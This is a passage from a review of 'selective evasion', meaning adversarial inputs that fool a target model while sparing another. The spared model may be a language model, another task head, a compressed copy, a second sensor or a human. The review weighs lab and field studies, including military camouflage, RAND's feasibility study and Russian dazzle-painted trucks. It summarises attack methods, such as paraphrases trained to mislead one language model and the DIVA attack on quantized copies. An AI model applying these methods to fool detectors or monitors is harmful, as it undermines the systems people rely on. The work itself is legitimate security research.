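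The researchers then added a constraint that checked whether each candidate edit made the target answer incorrectly while the other models answered correctly. With word replacements aimed at Mistral-7B, the gap grew from 0.065 to 0.14, almost entirely because the other models did better. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell by 0.13 instead of 0.12, while the other models, which had lost 0.05 and 0.06 without the constraint, now lost nothing or gained slightly. Several other results with the constraint cover only chemistry questions, so they can't be compared with accuracy on the full set.

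The constraint also worked on models of different sizes from one family, but it weakened the attack on the target. Without the constraint, word replacements aimed at the largest of three Llama-3.2 models lowered its score by 0.17 and the smaller models' scores by 0.08 and 0.03. With the constraint, the smaller models' scores did not fall, but the target's fell by only 0.10. This fits the geometry, since sparing a similar model uses up part of the allowed change.

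These attacks used the target's answer probabilities and required running every spared model. The researchers also trained another language model, using only the models' answers, to write paraphrases that misled Qwen2.5-7B and left the other models' answers unchanged. After two rounds of training on preferred and rejected paraphrases, Qwen2.5-7B had lost 0.09, Llama-3.1-8B 0.04 and Mistral-7B 0.01. Like the black-box method for images, this method was less selective and still depended on feedback from the target.

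### An enemy model that nobody can inspect

An army has full access to the model it wants to spare but has to guess at the target, the reverse of the gray-box attacker's position in Wang and colleagues' tests. Their results therefore don't give a success rate for an army, but they suggest where its errors would fall. In the tests, the attacker's uncertainty about the spared model led mostly to errors in that model, while the target was nearly always fooled. An army's uncertainty about the target would lead to failures to fool the enemy's model. The army could test every altered image on its own model before using it, so the likely failure would be a perturbation that does nothing. That is better than misleading its own vehicles, but the army might not discover the failure until the enemy reacted.

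The best recent evidence on how often a surrogate would succeed comes from deepfake detectors, which decide whether a picture of a face is authentic or manipulated. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors, one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data. They attacked each detector in two ways and tested the resulting images on the other 59. The attacks almost always fooled the detector they were computed on. Against the other detectors, the average success rate was 7.21% for one attack method and 19.52% for the second.

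An army that picked one surrogate blindly might expect a transfer rate in that range. The same figures mean that a perturbation computed on one detector left another unaffected 80% to 93% of the time, without any effort to spare it. Shi and colleagues found even lower transfer rates, 0.7% to 3.7%, between content filters with different image encoders, and considered this desirable for an attacker who runs their own filter. When models differ this much, the attacker's main difficulty is fooling the enemy's model, since the friendly one is easy to spare.

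Trying many surrogates helps a lot, but only if the attacker can test the perturbations on the target to find one that works. Mamede and colleagues counted an attack on an image as successful if a perturbation from any surrogate in a pool fooled the target. The success rate reached 64.48% even when they excluded surrogates that had the target's design or its complete training data. An army could run such tests on a captured system, or on a commercial product that the enemy also uses. Without such tests, 64.48% is an upper bound on the success rate for this pool of surrogates.

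The study also measured which similarities matter, by comparing pairs of detectors that shared a property with otherwise matched pairs that did not.

| Shared property | Added transfer, AutoAttack | Added transfer, CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.3 points | 13.5 points |
| Pretraining | 9.4 points | 21.3 points |
| Training data | 3.2 points | 19.0 points |
| Broad type of network | 3.7 points | 7.1 points |

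AutoAttack combines several standard attacks. CW-EOT computes a perturbation that must keep working under small rotations, shifts and noise, which is closer to what an attacker outside the laboratory would need. Its results also depended much more than AutoAttack's on whether the models shared pretraining and training data. An army that trained its detector on the same public images as the enemy would therefore find it harder to use CW-EOT to fool the enemy's detector without also fooling its own.

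### When both sides build on the same public model

Developers of image models usually start with a public base model, which turns images into general-purpose features, and tune it for their own task. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) studied the risk in this practice by tuning 352 models from 21 public base models. One attack used only the base model, and changed an image so that its features moved away from those of the original. It transferred better than almost all the attacks made with tuned surrogates, and often came close to an attack with full access to the target. Knowing the base model's weights was about as useful as knowing everything else about how the target was made. Retraining all of the target's weights greatly weakened the attacks from tuned surrogates, but the base-model attack remained effective. The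 paper also reports that this attack beat black-box attacks, but that comparison is less informative because the black-box attacks were limited to 10 queries per image.

*SW-ProxyCE* (2026), which studies models that read electrical recordings of the brain, also warns that keeping a tuned model private doesn't necessarily stop attacks computed on its public base, and that one base can expose many separate systems. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) describes an attack meant to make any model built on a public base output a label the attacker chose.

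The most useful thing for an army to know about an enemy's detector may be which public model it was built from. An attack on that model also threatens the army's own detector if it was built from the same one, so the army is in a better position if its detector has a different base.

Even then, selective evasion may be possible, because the army still knows how its own model was tuned. Suppose each detector adds a score from the shared base to a score from its own tuning, and reports a vehicle when the sum is positive. For a certain truck, each score is 1, so both sums are 2. The army lowers the base score by 3 and raises its own tuning score by 3. Its own sum stays at 2 and the enemy's falls to −1, even though the army hasn't seen the enemy's tuning.

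However, the two tunings may respond to the same things. If raising the army's tuning score by 3 also raises the enemy's by 1.5, the enemy's sum is 0.5 and its detector still reports the truck. Overlapping training data makes this more likely.

Defences can make models more alike too. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers add perturbed images with correct labels to the training data. If only the enemy trains this way, selective evasion can still work. With full access, Wang and colleagues fooled adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 at least 98% of the time, while ordinary networks of the same design had error rates of 0.41% or less. On ImageNet, sparing the ordinary VGG16 reduced success against the adversarially trained one from 97% to 73%.

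Selective evasion may be harder if both sides use adversarial training. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that adversarially trained classifiers become sensitive to the same parts of an image even when their designs differ, and that simple perturbations transfer between them more than between ordinary classifiers. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), which covered 36 models, likewise found that perturbations computed on adversarially trained models transfer better. If two armies both trained their detectors this way, each would find it easier to build a surrogate for the other's model, but harder to keep the resulting perturbation from affecting its own.

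## Can an input spare a task, a sensor or a human observer?

An attacker may want to spare another output of the same network, a larger version of the network on a server, a different kind of camera, or a person looking at the picture, so selective evasion doesn't require two armies with separate models.

### Another task in the same network

A self-driving car has to identify each part of a scene and estimate how far away it is. Developers often train one network for several such tasks, because this takes less computing than running a separate network for each. The early layers turn the image into features that all the tasks share. Each task has its own final layers, called a head, which turn the features into an answer. An ordinary attack on one task usually harms the others, because it disrupts features that every head uses.

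However, the heads use the features differently. Suppose the shared layers produce two features with values of 3 and 1. One head adds them and gets 4, and the other subtracts the second from the first and gets 2. If a perturbation lowers both features by 2, the sum falls to 0 but the difference is still 2.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy Multi-task Adversarial Attacks*, searched for such perturbations in trained networks. For a target task t and a perturbation δ of limited size, the aim is to

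maximize L_t(x + δ) subject to L_i(x + δ) ≤ L_i(x) for every other task i.

This objective requires each spared task to do at least as well as it did on the original image, whereas the friend-safe objective requires only that the spared model keep the right label. The condition is hard to enforce directly, so the program uses a weighted sum like that of Wang and colleagues, with tasks in place of models. After each step, it gives more weight to any spared task whose loss has risen above its original value.

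The table gives results for NYUv2, a collection of indoor scenes, when each colour value can change by up to 8 steps out of 255. Segmentation labels every pixel, and its score measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones. The third task is to estimate which way each surface faces.

| Target task | Other tasks | Segmentation score (higher is better) | Depth error | Surface-angle error |
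|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.6 | 40.6 | 23.4 |
| Segmentation | Ignored | 10.1 | 78.4 | 36.2 |
| Segmentation | Spared | 12.3 | 39.6 | 23.2 |
| Depth | Ignored | 14.6 | 240.5 | 41.2 |
| Depth | Spared | 52.8 | 225.1 | 22.4 |
| Surface angle | Ignored | 18.9 | 93.4 | 68.1 |
| Surface angle | Spared | 46.9 | 38.0 | 63.3 |

The selective attacks did 89% to 94% as much damage to the target task as the ordinary attacks, and left the other tasks no worse than before. On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, the selective attacks did more damage than the ordinary ones. Requiring an attack to spare other tasks can't make the best possible attack stronger, so the ordinary attacks were probably weaker than they could have been. Sparing the other tasks may therefore reduce the damage to the target task by more than these comparisons show.

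When the attack targeted depth, the segmentation score rose from 46.6 to 52.8. This is the "hypocritical" effect again, because the search pushed the network towards the true answers for the spared tasks. An attacker outside the laboratory would rarely know the true depth of every point in a scene, and would probably have to settle for keeping the network's other outputs roughly unchanged.

Adversarial training reduced the damage, but the attacks remained selective. On Cityscapes, an attack on segmentation lowered the segmentation score from 54.2 to 10.0 in an ordinary network and to 28.7 in an adversarially trained one, while the spared tasks stayed at or above their baseline in both. The baseline for the adversarially trained network is doubtful, because Guo and colleagues list identical scores on unaltered images for both networks, and adversarial training usually lowers accuracy somewhat.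 If the adversarially trained network actually started lower, the perturbations improved its performance on the spared tasks.

### A compressed copy of the same model

A large network often won't fit on a phone or a security camera, so developers compress it. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, typically as an 8-bit integer instead of a 32-bit number. Pruning sets the least useful weights to zero. In *A Tale of Two Models*, Hao, Awatramani and colleagues (2022) quantized three networks that classify ImageNet photographs. Each copy kept at least 96% of the original's accuracy, but on 6.3% to 8.1% of images only one of the two models was right.

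Their attack, called DIVA, widens this gap. It looks for a change of at most 8 steps out of 255 that maximizes

p_original(true label) − c · p_copy(true label),

where p is the probability a model gives to the true label and c sets how much fooling the copy counts. The team started from images that both models classified correctly. With full access to both, DIVA fooled the copy and spared the original on 92.3% to 97% of them. An ordinary attack on the copy managed this on only 30.2% to 50.9%, mostly because it fooled the original too. Sparing the original cost little, since DIVA fooled the copy only 1.7 to 3.6 points less often than the ordinary attack did.

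This is surprising, because very similar models were hard to separate in the toy case. One likely reason is that the copies differed from the originals by more than rounding. The team briefly retrained each copy after quantizing it, a common way to recover lost accuracy, and noticed that longer retraining made the two models disagree more. Pruned copies differed even more from the originals, and DIVA succeeded on at least 97.8% of images with them. But when the original was adversarially trained, DIVA's success rate fell to at most about 20%, perhaps because the boundaries of the original and the copy were then closer together.

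An attacker who buys the device has the copy but probably not the original, which stays on the company's server. Hao and colleagues therefore trained a full-precision surrogate to imitate the copy and used it in place of the original. This attack succeeded on 71.1% to 96.2% of images. When the attacker had neither model and needed surrogates for both, it succeeded on 30.3% to 77.2%.

A company that tested only the original model would miss these attacks. Hao and colleagues cite an estimate that Facebook's models run on more than 2,000 kinds of chip, and supporting so much hardware can take thousands of compressed versions. Engineers therefore tend to check and debug on the original. If they run an image that a compressed version misread through the original, they get the right answer and may conclude that no attack took place. To reproduce the error, they need the version that made it. An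 army that had a compressed detector on its drones and the original at headquarters would have the same problem.

Comparing the two models' accuracy would not reveal much either. In a face-recognition test, the original was 99.4% accurate and the copy 99.0%, yet DIVA succeeded on 98% of images. The copy identified one altered photograph of Nicolas Cage as Jerry Seinfeld with 95.7% confidence, while the original still recognised Cage.

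Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2021) give a similar warning in *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications*. Three of their compressed models disagreed with the originals on at most 0.62% of ordinary test images. But a program that kept altering an image until the two models disagreed succeeded from every starting image, for all 21 pairs of models they tested. It used only the models' outputs and needed about 25 queries per image on average. This is weaker than selective evasion, because the program counted any disagreement, even if the original model was wrong. They also trained a small add-on to correct the compressed models' outputs, which removed at most 48% of the disagreements.

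Compressing a network doesn't by itself make an attack selective. *Quantization Aware Attack* (2023) notes that earlier studies had found that attacks transferred poorly between versions of a network with different precision, but later results suggest that an attacker can't rely on this to spare one version. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations on surrogates trained to imitate a small CIFAR-10 classifier. These lowered accuracy by 47.3 points on the 8-bit version and 44.6 points on the full-precision one. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) tested adversarial patches on networks trained to resist them, and their success rate rose only from 24.8% at 32 bits to 31.3% at 2 bits.

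Huckelberry and colleagues also list older attacks that had very different effects on the two versions. One lowered full-precision accuracy by 82.2 points and 8-bit accuracy by only 5.2. These attacks repeatedly query the target model and are guided by small changes in its score, which rounding can hide. The gap therefore reflects how hard each version was to attack, and does not show that the same image fooled one version but not the other.

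### A different kind of sensor

An ordinary camera records the light a surface reflects, while a thermal camera records the infrared radiation the surface emits, which depends on its temperature and material. A pattern printed on a jacket changes the reflected light but may hardly change the temperature, so it may not appear in the thermal image. *AdvDyn* (2026), a paper on attacks against thermal detectors, calls visible-light methods ineffective against them for this reason. Radar sends out radio waves and records the echoes, which depend on an object's shape, size and material, so a thin layer of ink should make little difference.

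Unlike the friend-safe method, this way of sparing a model doesn't require the attacker to know the model's weights, and a software update won't undo it, because the perturbation barely reaches the model. But it only helps an army whose enemy lacks the second sensor, since an enemy that has one can also use it as a cross-check.

Sunlight can break the separation. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CDUPatch*, photographed printed colours with both kinds of camera and found that they warmed by different amounts. They model the surface temperature as

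T = (αG / εσ + T_air⁴)^(1/4),

where α is the share of sunlight the colour absorbs, G is the strength of the sunlight, ε (here not a size limit) is how readily the material emits heat, σ is a physical constant and temperatures are in kelvin. They put α at about 0.9 for black and 0.2 for white. With air at 20°C, moderate sun of 500 watts per square metre and an ε of 0.95, the formula gives 81°C for black and 37°C for white. It leaves out cooling by the air, so real differences would be much smaller, but a thermal camera can still pick them up. Long and colleagues, some of whom work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, used the effect to attack both kinds of detector with a single print. At night G is zero and the formula gives both colours the temperature of the air.

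Most of the measurements come from attempts to fool both sensors, so they are only indirect evidence about whether an input can spare one. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, computed a shape for patches that blocked body heat and stood out in visible light. In simulation, these patches hid a pedestrian from both a visible and a thermal detector in 73.3% of 120 image pairs.

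A longer version of the study, *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023), reports tests in which plain shapes replaced the computed ones. A rectangle lowered the visible detector's average precision (a measure that combines missed people and false alarms) by 17.1%, but the thermal detector's by only 0.8%. A circle affected the thermal detector more, with a drop of 42.3% compared with 26.8% for the visible one. The same object can therefore affect the two sensors very differently, even if it wasn't designed to. Over all five plain shapes, the drops average 24.9% for the visible detector and 14.0% for the thermal one. The paper gives 20.73% and 11.65%, apparently because it divided the totals by six.

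To fool both sensors, Wei and colleagues scored each shape on whichever detector it fooled less, which gave a success rate of 73.3% against both detectors together. When the search added the two scores instead, the rate fell to 50.8%, because gains against one detector offset failures against the other. With real patches, the success rate against both was 73.5% for a person facing the cameras indoors, 57% outdoors and 46.5% at an angle of 30 degrees.

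In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) got better results from all viewing angles with whole outfits. On average, the detectors missed people wearing these outfits 71% of the time in real footage, compared with 9% to 20% for people in ordinary clothes.

Their simulations also showed a form of selectivity they weren't looking for. An outfit computed against a detector that merges the visible and thermal images at the start fooled that detector every time, but fooled a pair of separate visible and thermal detectors only 1.0% of the time. The same outfit could therefore fool one army's system and not another's, even if both used identical cameras. The way a system combines its sensors can't fully explain the difference, because the outfit fooled another pair of separate detectors 48.6% of the time.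 Zhu and colleagues state that patterns made for one sensor don't transfer to the other, but they did not measure this.

### A person looking at the image

Most adversarial perturbations already spare people, because they are small enough that a person would still label the image correctly. The person may still notice the perturbation, for example by seeing a strange pattern on a truck while recognising it as a truck.

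In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether perturbations could mislead people as well as neural networks. They computed the perturbations against ten networks at once, after adding a layer to each network that blurred the image roughly as the eye does away from the centre of vision. The perturbations could change each colour value by up to 32 steps out of 255, a change people could notice.

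The 38 participants saw each image for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random noise, and then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". With so little time, they made mistakes even on unaltered photographs, so a small effect could show up in their accuracy.

To test whether the perturbations lowered accuracy just by making the picture worse, the team added the same perturbations upside down to create control images. This kept the perturbations' texture but broke their alignment with the image. In the sessions with cats and dogs, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on the perturbed images than on the clean ones, and 22 were less accurate on the perturbed images than on the control images. The average difference from the control was clear for cats and dogs and for broccoli and cabbage, but borderline for spiders and snakes.

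In another test, participants had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". In all three groups of images, they were more likely than chance to pick the label that the perturbation favoured. This is stronger evidence that the perturbations carried information about a particular class, because poor image quality alone would not favour either label. The bias was significant in people's quicker answers but not in their slowest ones.

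The effect on people was still much weaker than the effect on machines. The same kinds of perturbation succeeded 57% to 89% of the time against two networks that the team had not used to compute them, while people with unlimited time generally still saw the original object. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people may be protected by the brain's feedback connections, which have little time to act when an image is shown very briefly. They also allow that people may be just as vulnerable to other perturbations, and that perturbations computed on networks without such feedback may transfer poorly to people. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

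People can also fail where networks succeed, and the reverse. *Amicable Aid* showed this with pictures that people could not recognise but a network classified correctly. Human accuracy is therefore a poor guide to machine accuracy, and vice versa.

A perturbation that transfers better between machines may also be more likely to affect people. In an informal demonstration, Elsayed and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat that already looked somewhat like a dog. The result looked like a dog even on a long look, and the resemblance grew as they used more networks to compute the change. An army that can't inspect the enemy's detector might compute its perturbations on many substitute networks instead. One photograph is weak evidence, but it suggests that doing so could make the perturbations more likely to mislead the army's own soldiers at a glance.

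## Do such perturbations work on real objects and in the field?

Most of the experiments so far altered image files, where the attacker can set every pixel exactly. An army that wants to mislead a drone's detector has to alter a physical object, such as a truck. The pixels then depend on the enemy's camera, the weather and the drone's position, none of which the army controls.

### What changes between a file and an object

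Distance is the biggest problem. An object's width in pixels is its real width divided by its distance, times a constant that depends on the camera. Suppose the constant is 2,000, and an 8-metre truck carries a pattern whose finest details are 5 centimetres across. From 20 metres away, each detail covers 5 pixels. From 100 metres it covers 1 pixel, and from 400 metres a quarter of a pixel, so the camera blends neighbouring details into one colour. At that distance the truck is still 40 pixels wide, which may be enough for a detector to find it. The truck can therefore be recognisable over a wide range of distances at which the pattern is too fine for the camera to resolve.

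A flat pattern looks narrower from the side, and at 60 degrees from straight on it appears half as wide. Shade and low sun change its colours. Printers and paints can't produce every colour that a program might specify, and the camera adjusts the exposure, reduces noise and compresses the picture before the detector receives it. *On the adversarial robustness of aerial detection* (Chen and Chu, 2024), a review of attacks on detectors carried by aircraft, adds cloud to the conditions that an attacker can't control.

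The usual remedy is to compute the pattern over many simulated views at once. If δ is the pattern and t is a random combination of distance, angle and lighting, the program looks for the δ that gives the highest value of

average over t of L(t(x + δ)),

where L is high when the target model is wrong. A pattern that works in one view and fails in the rest scores badly.

Selective evasion works only in views where the friendly detector is right and the enemy's is wrong. Suppose a pattern fools the enemy's detector from 20 to 80 metres away, but also fools the friendly one under 50 metres. It is selective only between 50 and 80 metres, and the army can't keep the enemy's drone within that range. Perturbations that separate very similar models are especially likely to fail outdoors. Small crops, rotations and colour changes undid most of the perturbations Crawford and colleagues made, and a moving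 camera changes the picture much more.

### Patterns pasted onto real photographs

In *Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels* (2020), Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment tried to make classifiers mistake frigates for civilian ships. They marked an area on each frigate in 500 photographs and used a program to fill it with a computed pattern, slightly transparent and blurred at the edges so that it looked more like paint. They then tested the patterns on photographs of six frigates, without painting any ships.

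Løkken and colleagues tested some classifiers trained on 3,600 photographs of frigates and cruise ships, and others trained on 93,000 photographs of many kinds of military and civilian ship. A pattern computed against one of the frigate-and-cruise-ship classifiers fooled it on five of the six test photographs, but the three classifiers with broader training still confidently labelled all six ships as military. The researchers attribute this to the difference in training data. A selective attacker wants this kind of result, in which a pattern fools one classifier but not others, although the researchers weren't trying to spare any.

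Six photographs are very few. If they were a random sample, five successes would be compatible with a true success rate between about 36% and almost 100%, and the spared classifier's six correct answers would be compatible with an error rate of up to 46%. The separation was also less complete in the other direction. A pattern computed against a broadly trained classifier fooled a frigate-and-cruise-ship classifier of the same design on one photograph in six. Still, the result suggests that an army might protect its own detector simply by training it on a much wider variety of images than the enemy uses.

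The team also filled the marked areas with pieces of cruise-ship photographs and with a checkerboard. Every classifier still confidently recognised the frigates, so covering part of the ship with unusual imagery was not enough to fool them.

*Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, by van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf of the Dutch research institute TNO, tested a single faint pattern in 2024 on real footage of nine vehicles, from tanks to a pickup truck, driving in circles between 1,000 and 4,500 metres from the camera. The team laid the computed pattern over every frame, changing each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255. On daytime infrared video, the detector's mean average precision fell from 0.55 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. These scores are averages over distances that the team had not used to compute the pattern. The same pattern with its pixels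 shuffled lowered the score only to 0.46, and random noise of the same strength had no effect. The abstract reports a median reduction of over 95% across distances, but the median from the paper's table is 90%.

The vehicles and distances were real, but the pattern covered the whole frame instead of being put on a vehicle, so it didn't shrink as the vehicles got farther away. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a pattern painted on a vehicle would work. To use the pattern as tested, an attacker would need access to the camera or its video stream and full knowledge of the detector. Van Lier and colleagues consider such an attack unlikely because of the security around military systems, but potentially very damaging.

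It does contain another unplanned test of sparing. The team trained a separate detector for each of three kinds of footage, computed a pattern against each detector, and tried each pattern on the other kinds of footage. The table gives the average reduction in the detection score.

| Pattern computed for | Infrared, day | Infrared, night | Visible light, day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared, day | 97% | 39% | 29% |
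| Infrared, night | 42% | 87% | 18% |
| Visible light, day | 7% | 2% | 75% |

The visible-light pattern hardly affected the infrared detectors, while the infrared patterns moderately impaired the visible-light detector. An attacker who had broken into only one camera's stream would not need a pattern that affects only one type of detector, because the other camera's video would not contain the pattern.

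In a 2020 digital experiment described in Chen and Chu's review, Den Hollander and colleagues placed patches on images of military targets. The computed patches hid the targets much better than patches of random noise. Larger patches worked better but were easier to notice. The review lists 14 studies of attacks on optical sensors and classes six of them as digital. Chen and Chu consider digital tests a convenient way to study how attacks work under ideal conditions, but they regard physical attacks as the greater threat to sensors in use.

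### Printed patterns on real vehicles

The best direct comparison of the same pattern in digital and printed form is a test on an open-source licence-plate reader. In *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026) knew the reader's weights and computed a pattern to mount around one car's plate. Pasting the pattern into photographs reduced correct readings by 72.5%. Printing it and putting it on the car reduced them by 49.2% overall and by 60% in full sun. A second pattern, meant to make the reader output a particular wrong plate number, succeeded on 13.8% of the real photographs.

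At night, with a camera flash, the printed pattern increased correct readings by 35%. Licence plates reflect a flash strongly, so the plate was easy to read once the software had found it, and Kalidasu and Ganapathy think the pattern helped the software find it. This probably explains part of the gap between the digital and physical results, since the light in the scene doesn't affect a digitally pasted pattern. The viewing angle made little difference. Distance mattered, but mostly because the software was already worse at reading distant plates without the pattern.

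All of this happened within about 15 metres of the car, which is reasonable for a plate reader but very close for military surveillance. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, examined whether an enemy could hide a valuable vehicle from US military detectors. The researchers drove a Jeep around a remote property while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They tested printed patches on the Jeep and on the ground along its route against three detectors, each trained on a different collection of overhead images. The attacker in this scenario knew everything about the detectors.

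In digital tests, the patches reduced detection to nearly zero on all three. The printed patches worked only at low altitude. In one example from 100 feet (about 30 metres), they made a detector identify the Jeep as two separate objects. Above roughly that height, the camera could no longer resolve the patches clearly, and the detectors located the Jeep again. Zhang and colleagues give no success rate for the printed patches, so it is unclear how strong the effect was at low altitude.

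Neither the Jeep trial nor the licence-plate trial included a detector that the pattern was meant to spare. Kalidasu and Ganapathy also tested their pattern on a larger version of the model that finds the plate. The larger version's confidence fell by 14.2%, compared with 20.5% for the smaller one. A pattern bold enough to survive printing and changes of view therefore also affected a related model, which a selective attacker would want to avoid. In these military studies, the only evidence of a pattern sparing a second detector comes from pasted patterns, and in both cases the sparing was a by-product.

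### RAND's case against the threat

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. They argue that a real surveillance aircraft might film from about 250 kilometres away, far beyond the range of their own trial. By their reasoning, a patch might then have to be at least as large as a football field, which would rule out moving vehicles and leave only stationary targets.

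The football-field estimate depends on the camera. If a telephoto lens makes a distant Jeep look as large as it did from 30 metres, it enlarges the patch by the same amount. The TNO footage shows that cameras can record usable images of vehicles from several kilometres away. Whether a patch can work depends on how many pixels the vehicle covers when the enemy's detector first recognises it. If the detector can recognise a Jeep from very few pixels, as some of RAND's could, a patch on the Jeep is unlikely to work. If it needs a detailed image, the patch may be visible too.

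RAND also calculates that, at 30 frames per second, a patch with a 99% success rate would still expose a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that the detector's errors in successive frames are independent, as a note in the study acknowledges. But successive frames are nearly identical, so a patch that works in one will usually work in the next. The vehicle might stay hidden for much longer, then be detected in many frames in a row when the drone turned. RAND's argument is still sound, even if the figure is too precise, because a drone circling its target would get many different views.

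The study's other main objection is that an attacker needs to know a lot about the detector, but its own experiment only weakly supports this. Zhang and colleagues attacked a simple classifier of CIFAR-10 images that was normally 73% accurate. An attacker with full knowledge of the model could reduce its accuracy to 8%, and one who knew neither its design nor its training data could still reduce it to 18%. The researchers suggest that the images in CIFAR-10 may be so uniform that any surrogate model resembles the original. Attacks transfer between deepfake detectors at much lower rates, which fits this explanation, so missing knowledge may well be a bigger obstacle against a real military system than in this test.

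In one of RAND's experiments, the spared observer was a human. An enemy sends a voice message that its own soldiers must understand, but software listening in should fail to identify the speaker. The software identified the speaker correctly about 82% of the time on unaltered recordings in Chinese and 70% on recordings with a computed perturbation. Adding static lowered this to 56%, and reducing the sound quality slightly, in a way that listeners wouldn't notice, lowered it to 32%. The comparison is a little unfair because the researchers had designed the perturbation to fool transcription software instead. But it supports their more general point that an attacker often has an easier option. When they sent recordings over a real radio link, even the unaltered ones were too noisy for software to transcribe, so they couldn't usefully test the perturbation that way.

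The RAND study covers only hiding, not decoys, which make a detector report things that aren't there. A decoy can waste an enemy's time without working in every frame.

### A wargame that assumed success

A 2022 wargame seems to show a much more serious effect. In *The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field*, Chen used commercial software to simulate an air attack on an airfield with and without adversarial patterns. Without the patterns, the attackers' reconnaissance aircraft identified the target in 1 second, and fighters destroyed it after about 6 minutes without losses. With them, identification took 358 seconds and finding the exact position took 705. The reconnaissance aircraft had to fly to within about 3 nautical miles of the target, where air defences shot it down. The attackers lost four aircraft altogether and gave up after about 31 minutes.

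Chen's simulation used a coefficient for how well a reconnaissance unit could detect and identify the target, rather than computing a perturbation or running an image detector. Chen set the coefficient to 1 in the first version and to a random value between 0.1 and 0.9 in the second. The wargame therefore shows what might happen if a pattern worked that well, but it doesn't test whether one would. The two times also aren't directly comparable, because the first attack succeeded and the second ended in retreat. Chen reports only one result for each version, although a coefficient of 0.9 might lead to a very different battle from a coefficient of 0.1.

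The scenario also made the attackers unusually dependent on their software. Their commander already knew from intelligence that there was a target in the area, and airfields don't move, but they still waited for the software to identify it before attacking. The simulated pattern also worked at long range and failed close up, whereas RAND's printed patches disrupted detection from nearby and lost their effect as the drone climbed. A real pattern with that weakness would not have forced the reconnaissance aircraft to come closer.

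The wargame is more useful for illustrating how delays can add up. Even an imperfect pattern could be worth having if an enemy responds to each failed identification by sending an aircraft into danger.

### Tyres and dazzle paint

Satellite images from August 2023 show tyres covering the wings and part of the fuselage of a Russian bomber at the Engels-2 air base. An early report, The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack*, suggested that the tyres might break up the aircraft's infrared outline and so confuse missiles that compare a scene with stored images. It described the tactic's effectiveness as unknown.

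In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that "a lot of computer vision models" have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) treated this as confirmation of why Russia was using the tyres. The remark is reasonable evidence that such images cause problems for some models, but it included no error rates, and neither Moore nor the article described a missile that missed because of the tyres.

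In May 2026, photographs of Russian army trucks in bold, high-contrast paint began to appear on social media. Ukraine was then using drones to attack supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, identifies two makes of truck and at least two paint schemes. Newdick compares the schemes with the "dazzle" camouflage that the Royal Navy introduced in 1917 to make a ship's range and course harder to judge, but notes that the effectiveness of the truck paint is unknown.

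The claim that the paint works rests on expert opinion. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the images the classifier was trained on. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, agreed that unfamiliar patterns would affect a detector's performance. Neither described a test on the painted trucks. *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), a page from Humphreys's own UT Austin Radionavigation Lab, contains the same remarks and no measurements, so it isn't independent support.

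None of these reports suggests that anyone used a model to compute the paint or the placement of the tyres, whereas the adversarial perturbations in the experiments were computed. A computed perturbation exploits what a particular model has learned and may have no effect on another. If unusual paint works, it is because the training images contained nothing like it, which could be true of many detectors at once, including Russia's own. Unusual paint is also less certain to cause an error, since a detector may still recognise a truck by its shape. The Norwegian checkerboard and TNO's shuffled pattern had little or no effect, although neither was as drastic as repainting a whole vehicle.

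Researchers can test whether computing a pattern makes it more effective by comparing it with an uncomputed one of similar size and contrast, as the Norwegian and Dutch teams did. The same comparison would help with the trucks. If any bold paint works equally well, the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the enemy's model.

Unusual paint could produce selective evasion without any computed perturbation. The side that paints the trucks can photograph them and start retraining its own detector before the enemy has seen them. Until the enemy has retrained its detector too, only the friendly detector recognises the trucks. There is no report that Russia has done this.

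Human observers are a more immediate problem. Humphreys points out that a human can easily see through the disguise, and Newdick considers the paint useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to see the trucks, even through a camera. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises drone strikes. The paint might still help earlier, when software searches a large area and picks out objects for an operator to examine, because the operator may never notice a truck that the software misses. The paint may also have no effect on infrared cameras, especially at longer wavelengths.

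### Shirts and a car aimed at surveillance cameras

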